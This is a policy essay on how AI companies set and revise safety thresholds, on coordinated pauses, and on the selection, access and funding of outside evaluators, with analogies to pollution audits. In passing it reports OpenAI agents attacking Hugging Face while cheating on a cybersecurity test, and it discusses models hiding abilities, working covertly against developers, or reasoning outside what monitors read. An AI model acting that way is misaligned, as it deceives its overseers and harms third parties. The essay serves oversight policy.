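The Astra case also shows that a declaration can change little, since OpenAI itself judged whether its safeguards were good enough for a release. A declaration slows development only if it triggers a limit that the developer cannot waive.

Anthropic's policy once included a pledge to pause, which the company dropped when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It had revised an earlier commitment too. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth safety level by the time its models reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections in May 2025, it had published only high-level capability thresholds for the fourth level, without the detailed warning signs it had promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed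 to a revision from October 2024.

More changes followed in the summer of 2026. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists updated thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. The weapons threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to cause harm. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic reported that its models might give people trying to cause harm significant uplift (help beyond what they would otherwise have) but did not meet the new threshold. Significant uplift sounds very similar to significant help, so the models might have met the threshold under the old wording.

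There is a good case for letting someone revise thresholds, because whoever writes one has to guess what future models will be like. METR's criticisms in May also show how a company can overlook a danger that deserves its own threshold. But a company under commercial pressure will notice thresholds that are too strict sooner than those that are too lax. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi expects a company whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He also expects companies to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically hasn't. He would still like them to honour a threshold when they think the crossing should not count.

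A simple safeguard would be to require the company to test its current models against both the old and the new wording and publish both results. The company could still correct a bad threshold, but everyone would see whether the correction had spared it an obligation. A stricter rule would apply the new wording only to models whose training had not yet begun.

### Whether a developer can judge itself

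The case against letting developers judge their own thresholds has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Declaring a crossing costs the developer money, time or its lead.
2. Near a threshold, the evidence is often ambiguous enough to support either answer.
3. People who have to choose between two defensible answers tend to choose the cheaper one.
4. Outsiders cannot correct for this, because the developer holds the evidence.
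5. So a developer's statement that it has not crossed its threshold is weak evidence that it hasn't.

The strength of the first premise depends on what the threshold requires. Better security and monitoring are costly, but Anthropic would want much of both anyway. An order to stop training would cost far more, so a company's judgment of itself becomes less reliable as its framework becomes stricter. The August dispute supports the second premise. OpenAI's declarations count against the third premise if it is meant to hold without exception, but they are consistent with it as a tendency. They also suggest that outsiders should trust a company more when it says it has crossed a threshold than when it denies it, since admitting it goes against the company's interest.

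Developers can reply that only insiders know enough to judge. McCandlish made part of this argument when he wrote that outsiders have difficulty getting a strong sense of the pace because most research takes place inside the companies. METR's experience supports his point. Its view of what might hold back further progress changed several times as it received more detailed information, according to the passages that thezvi quotes. It also relied on frequent discussions with two Anthropic researchers, whom it considered the best informed on the subject.

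But insiders can share what they know with outside evaluators. After about 11 weeks with Anthropic's data, METR reached conclusions that McCandlish largely accepted. Insiders' knowledge is a good reason to involve them in the measuring, but a poor reason to let them declare the result.

*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that government, academia and civil society should help set and oversee the thresholds because the risks fall on everyone. This objection to companies judging themselves is about who has the right to accept a risk, so it would apply even to a company that was perfectly honest and knew more than outsiders did.

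### Who else could decide

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes four versions of a scheme in which one developer's test result can lead several companies to pause work. A model "fails" an evaluation if it shows a sufficiently dangerous ability. Its developer then stops training it, pauses the development and deployment of similar models, restricts access to any already released, and publishes no related research. Other developers are notified and do the same with their own similar models.

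The first is voluntary and relies on public pressure. It has the weaknesses of the present arrangements because each developer keeps all four powers, but a company can adopt it without waiting for anyone else.

In the second version, developers agree together on the conditions for a pause, so no single company could quietly loosen the threshold. But declaring a crossing would also affect competitors. A company far behind the leaders might lose little by failing its own model and halting theirs, while a leader would have a strong reason to argue that its model wasn't similar to the one that failed. Alaga and Schuett do not define "similar", and they leave the danger threshold for later work. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but it is easier to agree on this when "sufficiently" is not given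 a numerical value.

The third version gives the testing to a single auditor, and the participants agree to pause if any of their models fails. Because the pause is automatic, the auditor in effect also decides whether the threshold has been crossed. A separate adjudicator could make that decision instead, hearing the company and the auditor and then ruling within a fixed time. This would add a few days or weeks, but it would let a company challenge a faulty test before someone who had not run it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and elects some of its directors, could develop in this direction. The trust can demand an outside audit of the risk reports but had not done so by the time of the August report, according to The Next Web.

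In the fourth version, the law requires developers to run the evaluations and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities. Only a government can bind a company that refuses to join, and a regulator could fine one that ignores a pause. The main risks are that the government lacks expertise or changes political direction. The short life of the federal compute threshold showed that whoever wins an election may be able to change the rule.

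A standards body, like the committees that write engineering standards in other industries, could write and update the tests. It would ordinarily have no power to rule on a particular model, and large companies can afford to send more experts to its meetings than small companies or charities can. It would work best alongside a regulator that applies the body's standard to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, but can't rewrite it to suit one case.

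### The competition-law problem

Alaga and Schuett regard competition law as one of the main obstacles to their scheme. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that promise each other to pause have made an agreement, unlike a company that pauses on its own.

Good intentions may not make such an agreement lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the argument assumed that competition itself was unreasonable. In Europe, the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million in 2021 for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. That agreement also held back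 a technology, but it made cars dirtier than they could have been. A pacing agreement would be meant to make AI safer, and its members would need evidence that it did.

One possible exemption is in European law, which permits a restrictive agreement that improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, provided that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and some competition remains. A temporary limit on one dangerous kind of training would fit these conditions better than a general limit on progress.

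In the United States, companies can ask the Justice Department for a letter stating whether it intends to challenge their plan for a joint slowdown, though the letter doesn't stop private parties from suing. The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection by giving companies a defence against antitrust claims over voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defence. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to coordinate suppliers of medical equipment. US law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for a binding rule. Companies would be most secure if Congress required the slowdown or explicitly exempted it from antitrust law.

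Alaga and Schuett suggest that a third party could notify the other developers, which would avoid some antitrust concerns because rivals would not have to exchange sensitive information directly. However, if the developers all signed contracts with the same auditor, knowing that one failure would stop everyone, a court might still find an agreement among them.

### Ending a slowdown

Under Alaga and Schuett's proposed scheme, developers resume work only once they reach certain safety thresholds. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, guards it more closely against theft, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.

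If a company pauses because its model can break into computer systems, then before restarting it has to show that its safeguards can now handle that ability. The restart threshold cannot simply be that the model no longer has the ability, because the company will still know how to train such a model after a few months of waiting. Further training may suppress the ability in one model, but the next could have it again.

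Someone also has to bear the burden of proof. Ambiguous evidence prolongs the slowdown if the developer must show that its safeguards are adequate, but ends it if the authority must show that they are inadequate. The state legislators who called for a pacing framework did not say who would have to show that safety had progressed far enough, or to whom.

US drug regulation offers a workable model. When the Food and Drug Administration halts a clinical trial, the sponsor bears the burden of proof: it has to correct the problems and cannot resume until the agency agrees. The agency has 30 days to answer a complete response from the sponsor, so it is not allowed to prolong the halt by failing to reply.

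Repeated attempts also need a limit. Suppose a model with inadequate safeguards has a 10% chance of passing the restart test by luck. If the developer can retake the test every month and the results are independent, the chance of at least one pass within six months is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. The authority could require several passes in a row, or a different test after each failure, and should take earlier failures into account when it decides.

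In a joint slowdown, the rule must also specify whether companies restart together or separately. If they restart together, all of them must wait until the last failed model is fixed, and a company that is behind has little reason to hurry. Separate restarts reward the company that builds good safeguards first, but they would also reward the one that finds the most lenient judge unless the same authority decides every application to restart.

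## Who chooses the evaluators and what they are allowed to see

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the outside evaluators who began checking on them in autumn 2026, and negotiated with them over what they could see. Evaluators chosen this way can still be critical. METR told Anthropic in May that its evidence was inadequate, and Anthropic gave it much deeper access in October. But a developer less willing to hear criticism could have chosen a more lenient evaluator, and readers of that evaluator's report would have had trouble detecting the leniency.

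### Independence, competence and access

An evaluator is independent in selection if the developer does not control who does the evaluating. This depends on who appoints the evaluator, who can dismiss it or let its contract lapse, who approves the staff it sends, and what other business it does with the developer. Control over any one of these can be enough to compromise this independence. For example, a developer that must accept a regulator's choice of firm might still veto that firm's toughest researcher.

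The choice of evaluator can bias the result even if every candidate is honest. Suppose five equally competent evaluators each estimate a model's risk, and each estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10%. An evaluator picked at random would report 5% on average. A developer that knew their leanings well enough to pick the one with the lowest estimate would get 10% / (5 + 1), or about 1.7%, on average. With ten candidates, it would get about 0.9%.

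Competence is the ability to find and understand a problem, and access is the opportunity to look for it. An evaluator can have any one of the three qualities without the others. An accounting firm that a regulator drew by lot would be independent, but it might not notice that a model was hiding an ability. A developer's own safety researchers have competence and access but lack independence, because their employer can dismiss them. METR had the skill to test GPT-5.6 Sol in June but only limited access. METR (2026) reported that OpenAI let it send requests to the finished model and to a version without guardrails, let it read the model's raw reasoning, and updated OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. This is enough to test what a model does, but it reveals much less about how the company trained the model or what its staff worry about.

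Complete independence is rare in such a small field. Beth Barnes founded METR after three years at OpenAI, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* lists other ties that METR has disclosed. METR works in a research centre that also hosts AI company staff, some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company staff, and the companies give it free computing power, which is a reason to stay on good terms with them. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with those they assess. Past employment is less worrying than a current stake, because someone who has left a company and sold any shares in it has little to lose by criticising it. Barnes told TIME that she had been one of the most openly critical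 employees at OpenAI.

### Anthropic's evaluators

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty would test models and safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that embedded evaluators would be able to observe models during training, follow the decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees. It also acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see.

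Accenture also has a business built on Claude, Anthropic's model. Anthropic (2025) announced in December a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. NPR found that neither company's press release about the evaluation work addressed the possible conflict of interest. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a partner, but a damning report on Claude would make it harder for its consultants to sell services based on the model. Accenture also has a reason to be thorough, since clients who adopted Claude on its advice would blame it for a danger it had missed.

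A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported the letter without naming the signatories. Any specialist evaluators among the signatories would gain from the rule, because it would exclude some of the large consultancies that compete with them. But the rule has a good precedent in US law, which since 2002 has barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit, after Enron's auditor earned more from consulting for the company than from auditing it.

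Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started to give employee-like access to a team from METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, and that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the network) remain off limits. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

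The first two exclusions are easy to defend, but the third could hide a safety problem. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. If a new architecture let the model do more of that reasoning without writing it down, this monitoring would become less useful, and METR might learn of the change only from its effects. But METR also works with OpenAI, so Anthropic has an obvious reason to protect its designs. As a compromise, METR could ask whether a design change affects monitoring, and Anthropic would have to answer truthfully but could leave out the technical details.

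Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest tier. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations, while those in higher tiers see more and can publish more. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, started in the lowest tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic told Reuters it would consider giving SecureBio more access after the review. This makes sense if Anthropic wants to see good work first, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to please the company it is reviewing. Anthropic could reduce this problem by announcing in advance what an evaluator must do to move up.

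The size of METR's team drew criticism too. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the internal documents it could read with employee-level access. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Both men can be right, because six people with broad access can follow up a suspicion anywhere in the company but cannot check everything. A serious problem that the team reports deserves great weight, but the absence of a report is almost no evidence of safety in an area the team had no time to examine.

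### OpenAI, from the Hugging Face investigation to the November pilots

OpenAI brought in two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit to investigate the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had carried out while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. According to Mother Jones, the three had only two days on site at first, and OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They could not read all the material themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that these agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

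Short access most weakens findings that nothing was wrong. If the records contain only one decisive message, investigators who carefully read a randomly chosen tenth of them have a 10% chance of finding it, so finding nothing would tell them very little about whether such a message exists. More time on site would have let the investigators read more themselves and check more of what the agents reported.

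Tests before a release can be just as hurried. SecureBio disclosed that it got four business days with GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI had agreed to five, NPR reports. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies could "almost dictate terms" because they had all the bargaining power.

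In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. According to CNBC (2026), the company said they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed his characterisation and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

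The two accounts could describe the same conduct, because telling an evaluator something can also breach a confidentiality policy. If so, the dispute is about whether the policy should have allowed the disclosure. Whoever was right, staff who do not know exactly what they may tell an evaluator now have a strong reason to say nothing. A developer could address this with a written rule that protects anyone who answers an evaluator's questions in good faith.

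On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. The company had already tried to set the agenda in September by publishing four areas and seven principles that it wanted outside assessors to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The table compares the four assessors' work with METR's at Anthropic. The entries for OpenAI draw mainly on the company's terms as thezvi quotes them.

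| Evaluator and developer | What it examines | What the developer opens to it |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Roughly the internal systems that Anthropic's risk teams use |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
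| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, and safety documents |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Internal models and systems, to which it says it has "deep access" |

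Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, or about 500 person-days, far more than the Hugging Face investigators had. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site pilot, which the two organisations intend to follow with about eight weeks of work in early 2027. METR's second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on the two sides agreeing on its scope. Because these terms are short, OpenAI can drop an assessor it dislikes by not agreeing to another round.

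In many cases, OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team and can choose which employees they speak to, according to Mother Jones. Apollo's terms let OpenAI withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or the need to protect intellectual property. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts the Apollo team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI would therefore know about the contact before such an employee could discuss a complaint about the company with Apollo in any detail.

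### Whether this is employee-like access

Altman had promised in September that OpenAI's evaluators would have employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the station that the evaluators' access was very narrow. She said only two of the four seemed allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed.

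OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Her point about depth is fair, since Apollo may well see training records that an ordinary employee in another department never sees. But assessors have to ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, while ordinary employees can ask a colleague an awkward question without getting that colleague approved first.

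A more serious gap, which thezvi points out, is that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices. Amodei had proposed that evaluators check this. Anthropic has come considerably closer to that proposal, because METR's work there covers incidents and practices as well as risks, although Anthropic has few evaluators and chose them itself. OpenAI's assessors could still find important faults in its models, but they would probably not discover that managers had ignored a warning about one of them.

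Evaluators who work inside a company may also lack privacy from it, and deeper access can make this problem worse. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators, as well as developers, need privacy for others to trust the results. METR's team at Anthropic uses laptops that Anthropic issued. A company can ordinarily monitor its own equipment, so it could see which files an evaluator opened and guess what the evaluator suspected. It could then prepare an answer or, in the worst case, tamper with the evidence. A contract could forbid managers from looking at evaluators' activity and leave any monitoring to a small security team allowed to report only attempted theft or damage.

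### Taking the choice away from the developer

The least intrusive alternative is a public register of evaluators. In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills involving independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government licenses to check whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Senate Bill 813 sets up a framework for these organisations, and Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. CNBC reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bills. A register lets the public see who the auditors are, but a developer can still choose the most lenient one. Licensing gives the state more power, provided it is willing to withdraw the licence of an organisation that approves everyone.

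Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the federal FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Its main provisions include licensed verification organisations. Fathom, a policy nonprofit that had proposed a "marketplace" of such organisations in 2025, helped draft the language. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators could come to depend on large developers and start "rubber-stamping". A marketplace of licensed evaluators would still carry that risk if developers remained the customers. If the bill does not pass before the present Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

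A law can also make audits mandatory, and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 takes this approach. Developers then can't avoid scrutiny altogether, but the legislature still has to decide who picks the auditor. US public companies must have financial audits, yet they choose their own auditors. Since 2002, a committee of independent directors has made that choice at listed companies, instead of the managers whose accounts the auditor examines. AI companies could copy this quickly, because the White House accord already requires each signatory to have an independent board committee. The directors would still answer to shareholders, who may want the next model as soon as possible.

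Evaluators appointed by the government would be more independent of the company. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. METR also works inside the company it examines, but a bank examiner works for the regulator, and the bank can neither choose nor dismiss its examiner. The law also entitles examiners to see the bank's records, whereas METR has only the access that Anthropic agreed to give it. However, a government may struggle to hire examiners because AI companies can pay people with the necessary skills far more, and a new administration can tell examiners to ignore problems.

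Lawsuits are a slower way to get evidence that a company would rather keep private. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. California has to prove these allegations, but the parties to a lawsuit can usually demand internal documents and question employees under oath, which no voluntary evaluator can do. But a lawsuit normally comes after something has gone wrong, so it can't replace an evaluator who is there while the developer trains the model.

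Assigning evaluators at random has the best experimental support. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied auditors who measured pollution from industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally the plants chose and paid the auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and those plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much random assignment would achieve alone. A smokestack reading is also much easier to recheck than a judgment about whether a model is aligned.

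Jury selection might be a workable model for choosing AI evaluators. A regulator would keep a list of qualified evaluators and draw one at random, and the developer could object only for a stated reason, such as the evaluator's financial stake in a competitor. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) describes a related proposal, in which researchers asked companies to let independent reviewers decide which outsiders could test their models, so that companies would not select their own evaluators. Companies could adopt this proposal without a new law if they were willing to accept the reviewers' decisions.

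### The shortage of competent evaluators

One objection to these alternatives is that there are too few good evaluators to assign by lottery or government order. Freedman estimates that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, and many specialise, as SecureBio does in biology. METR had 20 employees in early 2024 and still had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026. Sending six people to each of five developers would take up more than 60% of its staff. A regulator that chose an evaluator at random might easily get one that could not do the job.

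The shortage also limits how strict conflict-of-interest rules can be. A lifetime ban on former employees of AI companies would exclude many of the people who know best how these companies work, including METR's founder. A waiting period and a ban on holding shares would do less harm. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors already include disclosure of conflicts and "cool off periods", and Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

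An evaluator that works at several developers, as METR now does at Anthropic and OpenAI, could protect most of their secrets by using separate teams that share conclusions but not technical details. Some would instead limit each evaluator to one developer, so that rivals cannot learn each other's secrets through a shared evaluator. If five developers each needed two evaluators, that rule would require ten qualified organisations, whereas five would be enough if each could send separate teams to two developers. An exclusive evaluator would also depend more on its one developer and could not compare companies to notice that one takes much greater risks than another.

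The shortage of evaluators is therefore a good reason to let them work for several developers and to phase in random assignment as the field grows. It does not explain why the developer should choose the evaluator, because a regulator could appoint METR to the same two companies. It also does not explain the limits on what evaluators may see. METR had asked OpenAI for a broader assessment than it got, so in that case the company's terms limited the work before any shortage did.

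## Who pays the evaluators

A developer that agrees to pay an evaluator $20 million over five years could deposit the whole sum with a bank that releases a fifth each year, regardless of what the evaluator finds. Or it could sign a one-year contract for $4 million and decide each year whether to renew. The developer pays the same total if it renews every year, but only under the one-year contract could the evaluator lose the remaining $16 million because of its first report.

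The conflict of interest therefore lies mainly in benefits that the developer can still grant or withhold after it has seen the findings, such as the next contract or other business. Let V be the profit that an evaluator expects from future evaluations for the developer, and B the profit from its other business with the developer. A lenient report raises the chance of keeping the future evaluations by p and the chance of keeping the other business by q. Someone discovers the leniency with probability d, which costs the evaluator L in lost clients, reputation or licences. Its expected gain from leniency is

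G = pV + qB − dL.

The formula omits the fee for the present report because the evaluator gets it whether or not it is lenient. If V is $10 million, p is 0.3, B is $40 million and q is 0.05, leniency is worth $5 million before any penalty. With a 10% chance of discovery, the evaluator would have to lose more than $50 million if discovered for honesty to pay better. Many people would be honest anyway, but G measures how much the arrangement relies on their honesty.

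The argument that this makes reports less trustworthy goes as follows:

1. The evaluator wants further work or other benefits from the developer.
2. The developer decides whether to provide them after seeing the findings.
3. The developer prefers findings that make it look safe.
4. Outsiders can't easily tell a lenient report from an accurate one.
5. So evaluators have a reason to be lenient, and lenient evaluators tend to get more of the work.

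The third premise is the least secure, because a developer may want to hear about faults before its customers do. LMArena (2026), a company that compares models by asking users which answers they prefer, sells evaluations to AI developers. Its sales reached a yearly rate of $30 million within four months of the service's launch. A developer that uses such results to improve its next model gains nothing from flattering ones, but it has much more reason to want them when the findings will be public or could force it to slow down.

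LMArena's business also illustrates a problem that the formula leaves out. Its paid evaluations measure how well models perform for users in fields such as software engineering, law and medicine, which is what its customers want to know. If evaluators' only income were developers' fees, they could report their results honestly and still leave the most worrying questions unexamined because nobody had paid for that work.

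### The Gujarat experiment

The pollution audits in Gujarat also provide the best experimental evidence on how to pay auditors. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the Indian state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year to measure their pollution and reported to the regulator.

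The system's rules already included safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, the regulator could strike off dishonest ones, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

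The researchers studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and left 240 of them under the old system. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from the central pool. They also had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

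Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points.

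Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them than at the plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system. Part of this difference came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the highest readings. Almost all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The way the regulator penalized plants probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases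 where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%.

The experiment couldn't separate the effects of these changes, and Duflo and colleagues argue that they depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could take a higher fee and audit no more accurately. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with some repeat measurements. The evidence for accuracy pay is separate but weaker. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations. But the researchers did not randomise the introduction of accuracy pay, so something else at the time could have caused the rise.

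### Credit ratings and company accounts

Two larger industries have the same problem. In one, companies that issue bonds usually pay the agencies that rate them. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The gap between the ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Issuers paid that agency in every case, so the size of the gap seems to depend on V and B as well as on who pays. However, the comparison wasn't an experiment, and companies with more business to offer may differ in other ways.

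In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required issuers to pay upfront. This stops an issuer from withholding the fee for a rating it dislikes, but the issuer can still take its next bond to another agency.

After Enron, US reforms limited the other services that auditors could sell to their audit clients, which reduced B in the formula. The reforms also created an oversight board that can investigate and fine auditors, which raises d and L. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted to require companies to change audit firms periodically, which would have limited V. Congress didn't adopt this, so a company can still reward its auditor by hiring it again.

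### What would carry over to AI

The most useful lesson from Gujarat is that changing an evaluator's incentives can change what it reports. The repeat measurements would be the hardest part to copy, because if two teams disagreed about whether a model would sabotage its developer's research, a third opinion wouldn't show which team was right.

Parts of an evaluation can still be repeated. A second team could rerun a fifth of the capability tests, or check whether a monitoring system was switched on during a given week. For the parts that can't be repeated, Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman that would suit AI better than it suits factories. Whoever employs the inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could have a model trained to hide a known fault and include it among the models an evaluator examines. An evaluator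 that missed several such faults would be incompetent or lenient, and either would be a reason to replace it. But the planted faults would have to resemble real ones, and nobody knows exactly what the most dangerous real ones look like.

The small number of developers also makes random checks a weaker deterrent. If an auditor takes ten readings and each has a 20% chance of being checked by a repeat measurement, the chance that at least one is checked is 89%. For an evaluator that writes one large report a year, it is only 20%. To deter leniency equally well, a regulator would have to check nearly every report on a frontier developer, which is probably feasible because there are so few.

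Assignments should also last longer than in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when an auditor must first learn a client's books, and a frontier developer's systems are at least as complicated. A three-year assignment with a fixed fee would give an evaluator time to learn those systems without giving the developer a say in what happens afterwards.

Even if all this worked, more honest reports might not make developers act more safely. The worst polluters in Gujarat cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their electricity, whereas the White House accord contains no penalties.

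### How evaluators are funded now

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic says that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt Claude, so both V and B are large. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025), Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic. That makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but it would create the same conflict of interest in any evaluation of OpenAI. Accenture's own investment may give it a reason to keep its evaluations credible, because the agreement lets it work for other developers too, and it will find few buyers for evaluations that nobody believes.

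Anthropic says that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources" rather than direct payment by the company being evaluated, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* traces the idea to a policy framework Anthropic published in June. In the meantime, Anthropic could remove much of the conflict of interest by committing several years' fees in advance and letting an outside body decide whether poor work justified ending the contract.

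The open letter on embedded evaluators, which more than 100 AI researchers signed, would forbid "any form of payment or other reward contingent on the evaluator's findings". This clearly rules out a bonus for a favourable report. It is less clear whether it rules out a one-year contract that the developer can decline to renew, since no such contract would mention the findings. The rule would be stronger if it required a minimum term and had someone other than the developer decide on renewal.

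METR charges developers no fee and, according to The Straits Times, says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. It has reported about $71 million in funding commitments. But it accepts free use of models, and its most valuable work requires access to developers' internal systems, which a developer can decline to offer again. METR's V in the formula is therefore large in terms of its mission, even though it is small in dollars.

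### Comparing the alternatives

| Source of money | Who could cut it after an unwelcome finding | Main further weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer fees | The developer | Developers pay for the questions they want answered |
| Philanthropy | The donors | Donors may hold shares in a developer or want a particular result |
| Levy on developers | Whoever runs the fund | It needs a law to be compulsory |
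| Public money | The legislature or the administration | Budgets change with politics |
| Insurers | The insurer | They care little about losses above the policy limit |

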